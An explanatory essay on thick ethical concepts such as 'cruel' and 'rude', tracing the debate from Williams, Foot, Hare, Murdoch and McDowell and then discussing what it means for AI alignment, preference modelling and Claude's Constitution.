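# Thick ethical concepts and whether AI can learn values from language

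## What is a thick ethical concept, and where did the idea come from?

A thick ethical concept is one, such as cruel, generous or cowardly, whose use involves both an evaluation and a substantial description. Philosophers contrast thick concepts with thin ones, such as good, bad, right and wrong, which are evaluative but have little descriptive content. If a witness says only "that was wrong", her listener learns that she condemns what happened but almost nothing about what it was. It might have been a theft, a broken promise or a false tax return. If she says "that was cruel", the listener also learns that someone suffered, and that whoever caused the suffering intended it or was indifferent to it.

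The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "selfish" as an example. Calling an act selfish normally counts against it, but many bad acts are not selfish, because a selfish person must put herself ahead of others to some significant degree. Some words outside ethics also combine evaluation and description, including words for thinkers (gullible, open-minded) and for works of art (banal, gracious).

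AI language models learn all these words from human text. If nobody can use "cruel" well without sharing the concern behind it, then a model that uses the word well has picked up some of that concern. But if it is possible to use the word well without sharing the concern, a model's fluent use is no evidence that it shares it.

### Williams's two marks

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave thick concepts their name in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include coward, lie, brutality and gratitude, and he identified two features such concepts share.

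Thick concepts are world-guided, meaning that whether they apply correctly depends on how the world is. People who have acquired the concept of a lie can apply it rightly or wrongly, and they often agree at once about whether a new case is a lie. They will disagree about some borderline cases, but Williams did not think this counted against his view, since the same happens with any imprecise concept.

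Thick concepts are also action-guiding, which means that when one applies, someone often has a reason to do or avoid something. The reason need not be decisive. A person can accept that a plan involves lying to a friend, count that against the plan, and still go ahead because the lie will keep the friend alive.

A. W. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection*, illustrates both marks with the concept of infidelity. Someone who accuses another person of infidelity is partly evaluating the situation, but must withdraw the charge if it turns out that the accused never went back on any relevant agreement. Moore adds that infidelity differs from a general concept such as rightness in being open to this kind of factual correction.

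Williams objected that moral philosophers had concentrated on "good", "right" and "ought" because they believed that more specific notions contained these general ones and added only factual detail. He thought this misdescribed the specific notions. It also obscured the fact that a society which conducts its ethical life in very general terms is a different sort of society from one that relies on words like "treachery" and "courage". He also denied that ordinary language displays a distinction between fact and value. In his view, theorists had brought that distinction to language, but found many words there that seem to join the two.

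The contrast with thin concepts can be challenged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a moral realist, who holds that there are objective facts about what is good and right, will say "wrong" is world-guided too, because whether the word truly applies depends on those facts. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon considers a possible repair, which is to treat world-guidedness as a matter of how much empirical content a concept has. The difference between thick and thin then seems to be one of degree, rather than the sharp line Williams drew. The example of the witness still works, because a realist and an anti-realist can agree that "cruel" narrows down what happened far more than "wrong" does.

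### The word "thick", and Hare's earlier distinction

Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from "thick description", a phrase that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz adapted. In *Thick Description* (1973), Geertz retells Ryle's example of two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one in an involuntary twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement, so a description of the movement alone would not distinguish the twitch from the wink. A thick description in Ryle's sense includes the intention and purpose, and Geertz emphasized what such details mean within a particular culture.

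None of this requires evaluation. For example, one can report that a boy winked without praising or blaming him. The dependence on local background carried over to Williams's usage, in which "chaste" has a point within a certain kind of sexual morality, and "noble" within a certain culture of honour.

The distinction is older than its name. R. M. Hare, the English philosopher whose theory Williams was attacking, had already separated "primarily evaluative" from "secondarily evaluative" words in *The Language of Morals* (1952). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he later equated the first with thin terms and the second with thick terms.

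Hare was a prescriptivist, meaning he held that moral judgements serve to tell people what to do. He therefore analysed a word like "cowardly" into two parts: a description of an act's character, and a claim that one ought not to do acts of that character. The description alone settles which acts the word covers, and Williams likened the evaluation to a flag attached to it. Williams rejected this analysis, drawing on John McDowell's argument that there may be no description that picks out the same acts independently of the evaluation. The underlying thought is that a person might be unable to pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its evaluative interest. In a note, Williams traced this thought to a seminar in the 1950s, where he heard it from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. Each of them later published her own case against Hare's picture of morality.

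### Foot's argument from "rude"

David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements with "is" to statements with "ought" without explaining how. Later philosophers turned this complaint into a rule that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely non-evaluative premises, though Williams thinks it reasonable to doubt that Hume meant anything that strong. Hare accepted the rule and concluded that every moral argument must rest on some principle that the speaker simply asserts. An opponent who agrees on all the facts can still deny that principle, so any moral argument may fail to settle the disagreement.

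Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, tested this on the word "rude". She observed that it has the features that Hare and his allies treat as the signs of an evaluative word. It expresses disapproval, people use it to discourage behaviour, and a speaker who applies it implies that, other things being equal, she would avoid behaving that way herself. But the word applies only to behaviour that causes offence by indicating lack of respect. Behaviour sometimes does this by convention, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house, and sometimes naturally, as when he pushes another person out of the way.

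Foot thought that no one could agree that a piece of behaviour meets this condition and still deny that it is rude. If someone did deny it, we would ask him what would be rude, and he would have no sensible answer. Suppose he says that walking slowly up to a front door is rude, but does not mean that it offends anyone. He is then using the word without the concept, much as someone sitting on a chair could call it a pile of hay without thinking that it is one. Nor could he have the same attitude to slow walkers that other people have to rudeness. He could scold children for walking slowly up to a door, but he could not apologise for doing it himself, since he would have to admit that it had offended nobody.

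Foot's own argument ends at "rude", which she takes to be a condemnatory word already. Later reconstructions add a line to bring the evaluation into the open:

1. This act causes offence by indicating lack of respect.
2. So this act is rude.
3. So this act is bad in a way.

Line 1 seems to state a fact, and line 3 is an evaluation. If the meanings of the words alone justify both steps, then anyone who accepts line 1 is committed to line 3, and at least one value judgement follows from a factual premise. Hare's opponent could then no longer agree on the facts and reject the evaluation.

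Foot's argument threatens the claim that facts never entail an evaluation of any kind. Even if it works, it does not settle what a person should do. Foot grants that a little rudeness is sometimes appropriate. Williams, who has no sympathy for Hare's theory, still accepts a narrower version of the claim. He holds that no set of premises, even one that includes everything a person wants, logically entails the answer to "what should I do, all things considered?", because the person has yet to judge what matters most on this occasion.

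### The reply from "lewd"

Hare answered in 1963 with an argument of the same form about an ethnic slur. From the fact that a man is a native of Germany, Foot's reasoning would seem to license the conclusion that a contemptuous word for Germans applies to him, and from there that one must despise him, which is absurd. Slurs may not work in the way that "rude" does, however, so more recent discussions, following Matti Eklund, prefer an ordinary thick term whose values many people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "lewd":

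1. This act is an overt sexual display.
2. So this act is lewd.
3. So this act is bad in a way.

Many people accept that some acts are overt sexual displays but don't think this makes the acts bad. Even if they are wrong about sexual morality, they do not contradict themselves. The argument must therefore fail somewhere between line 1 and line 3, and if the argument about "rude" has the same form, it fails in the same way. On this view, the facts establish at most that the act is "lewd" in a neutral sense, which a speaker can signal with scare quotes or tone of voice.

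Foot answers that someone who refuses to call an action rude may be rejecting a whole practice of praise and blame. A dispute with him over rudeness cannot break down because it never starts. But if he takes part in the practice and accepts the question "is this rude?", he cannot choose for himself what counts as evidence. Commentators in both encyclopedias offer a somewhat different answer on her behalf, that declining to use a word does not make it false of anything. Someone who hates the word "prune" and says "dried plum" is still looking at a prune, and perhaps the display is lewd whatever a tolerant onlooker calls it. Foot, however, brought up prunes as a contrast, writing that refusing to call an action rude is *not* like refusing to call dried plums prunes.

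Applied to "lewd", this seems a fair description of the tolerant onlooker, who does not judge people by that concept. But it means that the step from fact to evaluation binds only those who have agreed to use the concept, and the facts about the display do not oblige anyone to agree. A defender of Hume's rule can reply that the gap between fact and evaluation remains, but has moved to the point where a person either adopts the concept or doesn't.

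The prune answer has its own difficulty. If the display is lewd, and the onlooker is right that nothing is bad about it, then being lewd does not entail being bad, and the argument fails at its last step. The condemnation would then be part of what speakers usually convey with the word, not part of what makes the word true of something. Philosophers have not settled which account is right for thick terms in general.

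### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Foot's disputants argue over whether "rude" fits a piece of behaviour already in front of them. Murdoch, a novelist as well as a philosopher, was more interested in how a person comes to see someone as rude. She took this up in *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay published in The Yale Review in 1964 and later included in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, most professional philosophers know her work through that collection.

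Murdoch was criticizing a picture of the moral agent as something like a customer in a shop, who inspects the neutral facts and then freely chooses. Such an agent needs only the most general moral words, such as "good" and "right", to mark the choice. Murdoch thought this picture left out most of moral life, and she gave an example.

In Murdoch's example, a mother, M, dislikes her son's wife, D. She finds D good-hearted but unpolished, pert, brusque, "sometimes positively rude, always tiresomely juvenile", and feels that her son has married beneath him. M behaves beautifully throughout and never lets any of this show. In time she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as "refreshingly simple" rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, gay rather than noisy, and "delightfully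 youthful" rather than tiresomely juvenile. Murdoch invites the reader to suppose that D has emigrated or died in the meantime, so that the whole change takes place in M's mind.

Murdoch thinks that M has plainly been doing something worthwhile, which would have no moral interest if morality consisted only of choices and outward acts. It is natural to describe M as replacing one set of thick words with another. Murdoch calls such words "normative-descriptive" or secondary moral words, in contrast to primary, general ones like "good". She even suggests that the secondary words could do everything we need moral words to do. On this view, a person who sees a situation clearly enough will describe it in secondary words and act accordingly, without separately judging that the act is right. Murdoch writes, "I can only choose within the world I can see", and she thinks most of the choosing is already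 over by the time we make an explicit choice.

Murdoch recognises that a kinder description is not always a truer one. She concedes that some people would say M was deluding herself, and that in real life it might be very hard to tell. For her example, she stipulates that love or justice moved M. She also warns that a fashionable set of concepts can corrupt the people who adopt it, so a rich moral vocabulary does not by itself guarantee good judgement.

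She also thinks that people keep learning such words long after they learn to speak. She says there are two senses of knowing what a word means, and only the first has much to do with ordinary language. Knowledge in the second sense deepens over a lifetime, so a person has a different image of courage at forty than at twenty. It also depends on the particular people speakers apply the word to. To understand fully what M means by calling D "common", for example, one would have to know both women.

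Hare could try to describe M's change of mind in his own terms. "Juvenile" and "youthful" might give the same description with opposite evaluations attached, in which case M has kept her beliefs about D and reversed her attitude. "Vulgar" and "refreshingly simple" are harder to treat that way, since it is not obvious what neutral description of D's manners they would share.

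## Can someone use "cruel" correctly without caring about cruelty?

Hare's analysis implies that someone can, because the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" alone determines which acts the word covers. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* gives the general formula, which Hare shared with the philosopher Charles Stevenson: to call something X is to say that it has the purely descriptive qualities A, B and C, and to approve or disapprove of it because it has them. A person could then learn A, B and C and apply "cruel" correctly all her life without caring whether anyone is cruel. One way to test this analysis is to try to find A, B and C.

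### Trying to define "cruel" without evaluation

If we define a cruel act as one that deliberately causes suffering, the definition includes some acts that aren't cruel and leaves out some that are. A surgeon who sets a broken leg on a mountainside without anaesthetic deliberately does something she knows will be agony for her patient, but nobody thinks she is cruel. Now suppose some students vote an unpopular boy king of the school dance as a joke, and he is delighted and never finds out why people were laughing. He doesn't suffer, but most people would call the joke cruel. The definition also leaves out a father who hardly speaks to his small daughter for years because she bores him. She suffers a great deal, but he never set out to hurt her.

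A repaired definition might say that conduct is cruel if it causes suffering or humiliation, whether on purpose or through indifference, and is not meant to benefit the person it harms. This classifies the surgeon, the students and the father correctly, although "humiliation" may not be a neutral word itself. But the definition gets other cases wrong. It covers an ordinary prison sentence, which few people would call cruel, because a judge who imprisons a violent robber knows that the robber will suffer and does it to protect other people, not to benefit him. A headmaster who flogs children for spelling mistakes is cruel even if he sincerely believes that the pain will improve them, but the definition excludes him because he means to benefit the children.

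One could instead define cruel conduct as conduct that causes more suffering or humiliation than its purpose justifies. This handles the judge and the headmaster, but "justifies" is an evaluative word. Replacing it with "requires" fails for a torturer who wants to watch someone suffer, because he may cause exactly as much suffering as his purpose requires. To get his case right, one has to judge that the purpose is not worth the suffering.

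Three failed attempts do not prove that no neutral definition exists, but Margaret Little thinks there is none. Väyrynen quotes her in *Shapelessness in Context*. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget someone when sending out party invitations, while the pain of a spinal tap is different. Little thinks nobody can say what the first three have in common, or why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

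### McDowell's argument

In *Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell gave a reason to expect such searches to fail. His targets, as Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, were Hare and J. L. Mackie. McDowell took both to hold that values are not real features of the world. On that view, someone who calls an act cruel must be detecting some neutral feature of the act and responding to it with an attitude. Later writers turned McDowell's remarks into an argument about thick concepts in particular. Adapted from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it runs:

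1. If "cruel" splits into an evaluation and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases, then an outsider could master the word's extension without grasping its evaluative point.
2. No outsider could do this.
3. So "cruel" does not split in this way.

The extension of "cruel" is the set of actual and possible cases to which it correctly applies, so the outsider can't master the word just by memorising past examples. She also has to get new cases right and notice her own mistakes.

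The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the dispute is about the second premise. That premise rests on the idea that how people "go on" from one use of a concept to the next depends on the interest the concept serves. Williams first heard this idea from Foot and Murdoch, and he describes it as basically Wittgenstein's. Suppose an outsider has seen people apply "cruel" to the flogging and the joke but not to the surgery. If she has no idea what troubles them about the first two, she has little basis for deciding whether the word applies in the judge's case.

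### Why the argument needs shapelessness

An outsider who doesn't care about cruelty might still learn to apply "cruel" correctly. People used "water" for thousands of years without knowing that water is H2O, and a visiting chemist with no interest in drinking or washing could sort samples correctly by testing them. Perhaps cruel acts also share some neutral property, however complicated, that no speaker has noticed. If so, an outsider could in principle find it, and premise 2 would be false.

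A defender of the argument can exclude this possibility with a thesis called shapelessness, which holds that the cases covered by an evaluative word share no unifying similarity that anyone can state in non-evaluative terms. If the thesis is true, the outsider can't find a neutral pattern because none exists, not just because English lacks a word for it.

McDowell argued that cruel acts may share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms, even if cruelty supervenes on neutral facts. Most philosophers accept this supervenience, which means that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral respect, such as what someone did, felt or intended. But it guarantees only that there will be *some* neutral difference between a cruel act and one that isn't cruel, not that the difference will be the same each time. Someone could list every cruel act so far in neutral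 terms and still have no neutral way to say why those acts belong together, and so no way to extend the list.

Simon Kirchin, whom Väyrynen also quotes, gives an example of how the relevant features shift. It might be cruel to refuse chocolate to a young child who desperately wants it. Refusing can be kind if the chocolate may rot her teeth. But if someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, it might be kinder to share the chocolate despite the risk to her teeth.

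Examples like this make shapelessness plausible but do not establish it. Roberts, who thinks that inseparabilists have to accept the thesis, says that McDowell offers no positive argument for it and only tries to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen raises the deeper doubt that the difficulty of defining "cruel" might have nothing to do with evaluation. It is also hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, and philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even "horse" or "red" in other terms, yet these words are not evaluative. McDowell could accept the comparison, because he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire in training. But then the outsider might only lack training in the practice, rather than be missing an evaluative point.

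The attempts to define "cruel" offer a partial reply to Väyrynen. They still lacked a judgement about whether a purpose was worth the suffering, and attempts to define "horse" have no similar gap. This is evidence that evaluation helps determine what "cruel" covers, though it falls well short of showing that no neutral pattern exists.

### How separability can survive

Separability is the view that the evaluation and the description in a thick concept are distinct parts that can in principle be separated, and inseparability is the opposite view. McDowell's argument rules out only a separation in which the descriptive part covers exactly the same cases as the word, so it does not establish inseparability, although it can seem to.

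Hare proposed such a split. He held that anyone who judges an act bad because of certain neutral features must, to be consistent, judge every other act with those features bad too. Someone could then pick out the cases by those features alone. Roberts concludes that the argument works against Hare if nobody can determine which cases a thick word applies to without making some evaluations. But other separabilists accept that nobody can do this and still keep the two parts distinct.

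Simon Blackburn imagines people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They might not use that tone about Pavarotti, because they admire him too much in other ways. An outsider who knew only that they sneer at fat people would wrongly expect them to sneer at him. To predict their usage, she would have to understand what they look down on and what they respect. But the sneer is plainly separate from the description, so an evaluation can affect which cases a term covers even when it can be separated from the description.

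Stephan Burton's analysis applies the same idea to the meaning of thick words. It would define "cruel" as something like "bad in a certain way in virtue of some particular instance of causing suffering". The surgeon and the headmaster both cause suffering, but only the headmaster's act is bad because of it, so only his act is cruel. The weak point is the phrase "in a certain way". A driver who glances at the radio and hits a cyclist does something bad because of the suffering it causes, but he is careless rather than cruel. If the phrase means "in the way that cruel acts are bad", the analysis is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about whether anyone could tell which instances count without already understanding the thick word.

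Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka try to avoid the circle by using only general words such as "good" to express the evaluation in thick concepts. In the first of their two patterns, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain properties as a distribution that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of "just" does not specify these properties, so an egalitarian and a libertarian can share the concept and disagree about which distributions are just. The second pattern, for virtues and vices, includes another evaluation in the description. Roughly, an act is courageous if the agent accepts harm or the risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and the act is good for that reason. Someone therefore has to know which goods are worth the risk to tell which acts are courageous.

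The second pattern defines a cruel act roughly as one that inflicts or disregards suffering for the sake of goods too small to outweigh it, and that is bad for that reason. This definition needs refining, since it may still include the careless driver, but it is close to the third definition above, which relied on "justifies". A separabilist can therefore treat that third definition as a partial success, because she only needs a definition that combines neutral descriptions with thin evaluations, not one free of all evaluation. She can also agree with premise 2, because an outsider who doesn't know how the insiders weigh goods against suffering will misapply the word.

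Another defence holds that the evaluation isn't part of a thick word's meaning. In a 2013 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Väyrynen argues that it comes from how people use the word. Speakers know that those who call things "chaste" or "cruel" mostly share certain values, so the words normally convey those values as background. Part of the evidence is that someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", to say "Isolde isn't chaste", or even to ask whether she is. If the praise were simply part of what the first sentence asserts, this person should be comfortable denying it. The usual evaluation seems to disappear in an example from Matti Eklund, in which a visitor enjoys a carnival, complains that it wasn't lewd, and hopes it will be lewd next year.

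There is also evidence on the other side, since "That was cruel, and not bad in any way for it" sounds like a contradiction. Willemsen and Reuter tested blunt denials of this kind in 2021 and found that they do sound wrong. According to the encyclopedia, this does not settle the matter, because some kinds of background assumption are also hard to deny so directly.

Inseparabilists therefore need more than McDowell's argument. Roberts says they must also hold that calling an act tactful evaluates it directly, rather than by implying that it is good in some respect. Kirchin takes this view in *Thick Evaluation* (2017). He thinks thick concepts are as evaluative as thin ones but more specific, so describing them as a mixture of two ingredients is misleading. This position is coherent, but the example of "cruel" does not establish it, since Elstein and Hurka's account fits the example about as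 well.

### Williams's sympathetic observer

McDowell's outsider does not grasp the evaluative outlook of the people she watches. But a person can grasp an outlook without holding it, a possibility Williams thought very important. His sympathetic observer can report how a community uses its concept, anticipate new uses, and even join discussions about it, without sharing the community's values. For example, a historian of duelling might know which remarks would dishonour an officer in 1800 and which he could let pass. To judge a case that no document mentions, she has to see what the officers were trying to protect, but she does not have to believe that anyone should ever fight a duel.

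Williams thought that such an observer must grasp the point of the concept in imagination, and cannot treat it as an odd device for sorting neutral features of the world. He agreed with McDowell on this, although he claimed only that it was "very plausible" that some ethical concepts require it. He complained that McDowell had allowed for the observer but drawn no conclusions from the possibility.

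Suppose that the headman of a community says "The boy is F", where F is one of its thick concepts. The observer won't say this herself, because F is not her concept, but Williams argues that she can still call the headman's statement true. He compares her to an outsider at an imaginary school whose pupils call one building "Weeds", under a rule that only members of the school may use the name. The outsider may not say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can report that Smith said so and add that Smith was right. Williams admits that the parallel is imperfect, because the outsider has another name for the building and the observer may have no independent word for F. She can still speak of "what they call F", and using this phrase intelligently shows that she understands them.

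Williams then asks whether the people who do use such concepts have ethical knowledge. He imagines a "hypertraditional society", in which everyone shares the same thick concepts and hardly anyone reflects on them. Its members know something only if they believe it, it is true, and it is no accident that their belief is true. They can meet the last condition, because they withdraw a judgement when they find they had the facts wrong.

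Whether the judgements are true depends on how much they imply. On what Williams calls the objectivist model, the members are trying to discover the truth about values, so calling the boy F also implies answers to questions they have never asked, such as whether F is a good way to assess people. Those answers may well be wrong. On the other model, which Williams prefers, their judgements are part of a way of living and carry no such implications, so the members can know that the boy is F.

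Suppose the members begin to reflect. They compare their way of life with others and ask whether it is a good one, and some of them give up the concept F. Those who do can no longer make the judgements that their knowledge consisted of, and Williams does not believe that reflection supplies new ethical knowledge to replace it. He concludes that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether people who lose a conviction also lose the concept. They might use the concept to evaluate things differently, or keep it without using it. Williams's idea of a sympathetic observer strengthens this objection. A woman who has given up F could become such an observer of her earlier self. She could still tell which boys her neighbours would call F, and agree that they speak truly when they do. She could no longer call anyone F in her own voice or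 live by the concept, which is a real loss, but "destroy" seems a strong word for it.

### Applying the word, understanding its point, and being guided by it

"Knowing what cruelty is" can refer to three different abilities. A person can *apply* the word "cruel", sorting cases, including new ones, as competent speakers do. She can *understand its point*, seeing what those speakers care about and why such cases matter to them. And she can be *guided* by it, treating an act's cruelty as a reason not to do it.

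Hare's analysis allows a person to apply "cruel" correctly without understanding its point or caring about cruelty. McDowell's argument links applying the word to understanding its point, since premise 2 is that an outsider could not apply it without that understanding. Blackburn, Burton, and Elstein and Hurka can all keep this link while rejecting inseparability. The link is looser on Väyrynen's account, because a word's usual evaluation is something speakers know about each other and not part of its meaning.

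None of these arguments shows that someone who can apply the word must be guided by it. Philosophers sometimes obscure this by writing of "sharing" an evaluative outlook where the argument supports only "grasping" it. Williams first describes the outsider as someone who does not share the outlook, then introduces a sympathetic observer who understands the concept without sharing it. That observer is a counterexample to the stronger idea Williams heard in the 1950s, that a person might have to share a concept's evaluative interest to pick it up. In other work, on the motives of virtuous people, McDowell rejects the view that action always depends on a desire as well as a belief. Rejecting that view could tie understanding more closely to guidance, but Williams declined to follow him.

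Cruelty itself gives a reason to separate using the word correctly from being guided by it. A skilled bully knows which remark will hurt most and understands why it would appal other people, and he chooses it for that reason. Hare imagined someone saying that the cruelty of an act was "just what made it such fun".

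## How have writers on AI used the distinction?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral standards into machines. Suppose a programmer gives a care robot the rule "never do anything cruel". The robot can't follow this rule unless it can tell which acts are cruel, so the programmer has to define "cruel" for it or find a way for it to learn the word. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that defining a thick concept for a machine assumes that the concept's evaluation and description can be separated. He attributes the view that they can be separated to Hare and Blackburn, and the opposite view to Williams and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam.

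Stenseke thinks that thick words add no computational difficulty of their own if separation works and moral statements can be true or false. A machine could then reason with them as it does with other terms in a formal language, though that is often hard. But someone would first have to know what every moral term means, and encode the terms and the relations between them. He thinks this is feasible for a toaster, whose sensors can distinguish under-baked, baked and burnt bread, so that "this toast is bad" reports a fact about the toast. People agree far less about moral terms than about whether toast is burnt.

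But separability alone would not give the programmer what she needs. A robot using Elstein and Hurka's definition of "cruel", for example, would still have to judge which goods outweigh which suffering. Only a fully neutral definition, of the kind Hare believed in, would remove the need for that judgement.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One is that nobody can codify moral judgement. They argue that seeing what a situation demands takes more than applying rules, so a machine that only applies rules will lack something a good soldier has. They trace this idea to McDowell and also cite Little, whose doubts about neutral definitions of "cruel" are part of the same outlook.

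Their other objection applies even to a machine that never makes a moral mistake. Purves and colleagues think a machine cannot act for the right reasons, because it cannot treat anything as a reason. On Scanlon's account, treating something as a reason requires an attitude like a belief that it counts in favour of acting. On Mark Schroeder's account, the consideration has to strike the agent as salient. They think AI is capable of neither. They compare autonomous weapons to a sociopathic soldier. Even if he shoots only legitimate targets, most people would be uneasy about a policy of recruiting soldiers like him. They don't regard the objection as decisive, since weapons that made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers might still be justified.

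Stenseke's observation and the point about codifying are both weak objections to a system that learns from examples. A language model learns "cruel" from a vast number of sentences in which people use it, without anyone having to define it. People learn the word from examples too, and McDowell never denied that they succeed. A network that handled "cruel" perfectly would not show that cruel acts share a pattern in neutral terms, because its inputs are descriptions by human authors, full of words like "spiteful" and "humiliated", which are not neutral. This holds even though a trained network is a finite set of numbers that fixes a response to every input, and so might look like the code that Little said nobody could write.

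The objection about reasons does carry over, because it concerns what lies behind a machine's behaviour, not how the machine got its concepts. In 2015 Purves and colleagues were thinking of weapons with narrow abilities that could not hold a conversation. *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes a more favourable view of recent language models, which can reason coherently about how general moral commitments apply to particular situations, and can govern their behaviour by long documents that go well beyond lists of permitted acts. The paper also argues that if researchers can establish that a system is *not* acting from a given reason, they can presumably establish when it is. That would make part of the objection testable, though such a test will not satisfy someone who thinks that treating something as a reason requires conscious experience.

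### Why preferences leave something out

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, and it has mostly represented those values as preferences. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies and choose the better ones, and training then favours replies of the kind they chose. A standard assumption behind such methods is that the probability of someone choosing option *c* follows the rule

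P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[U(*c*)])

Here U is a single number for how much the person prefers an outcome, E is the average over what might happen, and β measures how reliably she picks the option she prefers. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and when β is large, she almost always picks the option she prefers.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference is an extremely thin concept, because mathematically it is just an ordering of two options. The ordering can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement, but none of these readings includes the person's reasons. Without those reasons, the paper argues, a system is unlikely to predict what the person would endorse when the options are new.

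Suppose Nadia's brother asks what she thinks of his novel, which she finds dull. She can tell him so bluntly, praise it, or tell him which two chapters work and why the rest don't. She chooses the last. An observer who records only her choice learns that she prefers this reply to the other two. But he has little idea what she would do if her brother had weeks to live and had printed the book for his family, because he doesn't know that she was weighing honesty against kindness.

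Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model decisions in three stages, called evaluate, commensurate and decide. In the first stage, Nadia assesses the replies separately under each concept. On honesty, the blunt reply and the one about the two chapters rank above praise. On kindness, praise ranks first and the blunt reply last. In the second stage, she combines these assessments in a way that depends on the situation. If her brother is about to spend his savings on publishing the book, honesty will count for more, and she may rank even the blunt reply above praise. If he is dying, praise may come first. In the third, she acts on the resulting ranking.

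The second stage need not produce a complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either option is better, and still not think that they are equally good.

A defender of preferences could make honesty and kindness separately weighted inputs to U, but combining them into a single number implies a rate of exchange that people do not always have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that applying an evaluative concept takes more than detecting a feature. To judge whether an act was helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought her closer to it.

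The defender might also let U range over whole histories, so that it gives one answer for the dying brother and another for the brother with savings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions can be this flexible, but object that a few observed choices then fit far too many utility functions, including a useless one that assigns a value of one to exactly what the person did. This seems to me the stronger part of their case, since it holds even if Nadia can always say how much honesty is worth to her.

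Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply the evaluations in the first stage. By imitating human text, these models appear to learn the roles that words play in relation to one another, so they might approximate the meanings of many evaluative concepts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought the language models of 2024 were too weak at combining concepts to serve on their own as models of human beings, and proposed building the language models' approximate knowledge into a more structured model, such as the three stages.

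They intend the three stages as a description of how people decide, not as a design for AI. A system could use the stages to predict Nadia's reply without itself giving any weight to honesty or kindness, which would put it at best in the position of Williams's sympathetic observer. For the AI's own conduct, they instead propose standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

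### Formal structure or ordinary words?

Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman et al., 2025), which calls for "thick models of value" to replace both preferences and "values-as-text", the practice of writing values down in plain language and relying on a model to interpret them.

Edelman and colleagues argue that unstructured text is a poor basis for reasoning about values, even though it can mention honesty, unlike a preference ranking. Suppose a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing would help her learn, and explaining the concepts would do a little of both. The instruction doesn't settle which of these is helpful, so the model relies on patterns from its training and may respond differently next time. If the developer then adds "but be safe", nobody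 can predict how the two instructions will interact.

Text also includes things that are not values. People who contribute a phrase like "Family Values" may be signalling their political allegiance or abbreviating a considered view about the welfare of children.

Edelman and colleagues therefore want something like a grammar for values, which would restrict what can count as a value while leaving open which values anyone holds. It would exclude, for example, criteria that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. Their main illustration is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what a person would attend to in choosing a reply, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, instead of collecting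 labels like "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, relies much more heavily on ordinary words. It sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. Askell and colleagues use the words "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because they expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default, given how much human text it learned from. They also think that encouraging some human-like qualities may be good in itself. When they use an ethical term without explaining it, they mean whatever it normally means in that context. They argue that Claude, like people, can be ethical without first settling the definition of "goodness".

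They defend this approach by arguing that rules often fail to cover unforeseen situations and that narrow training can have broad effects. For example, if Claude learned to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not help the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person.

Edelman and colleagues wrote before this constitution appeared, and they were discussing documents with short principles such as "be helpful, harmless, and honest". Askell and colleagues explain such words at much greater length. They want Claude to consider a person's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing when it helps them, which gives it some reason not to hand the student her answers. But they also want Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives, and the student may have decided that she only wants to pass. Claude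 still has to weigh these considerations, so the worry about inconsistent interpretation remains. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgement makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. For the most serious cases, such as helping someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties, they impose absolute prohibitions instead.

Askell and colleagues also depart from ordinary usage when they want a stricter standard. They say that Claude should not tell even white lies, though most people would still call a woman honest if she claimed to love a present she disliked. The word "honest" alone would not have conveyed this standard, so they had to write it down.

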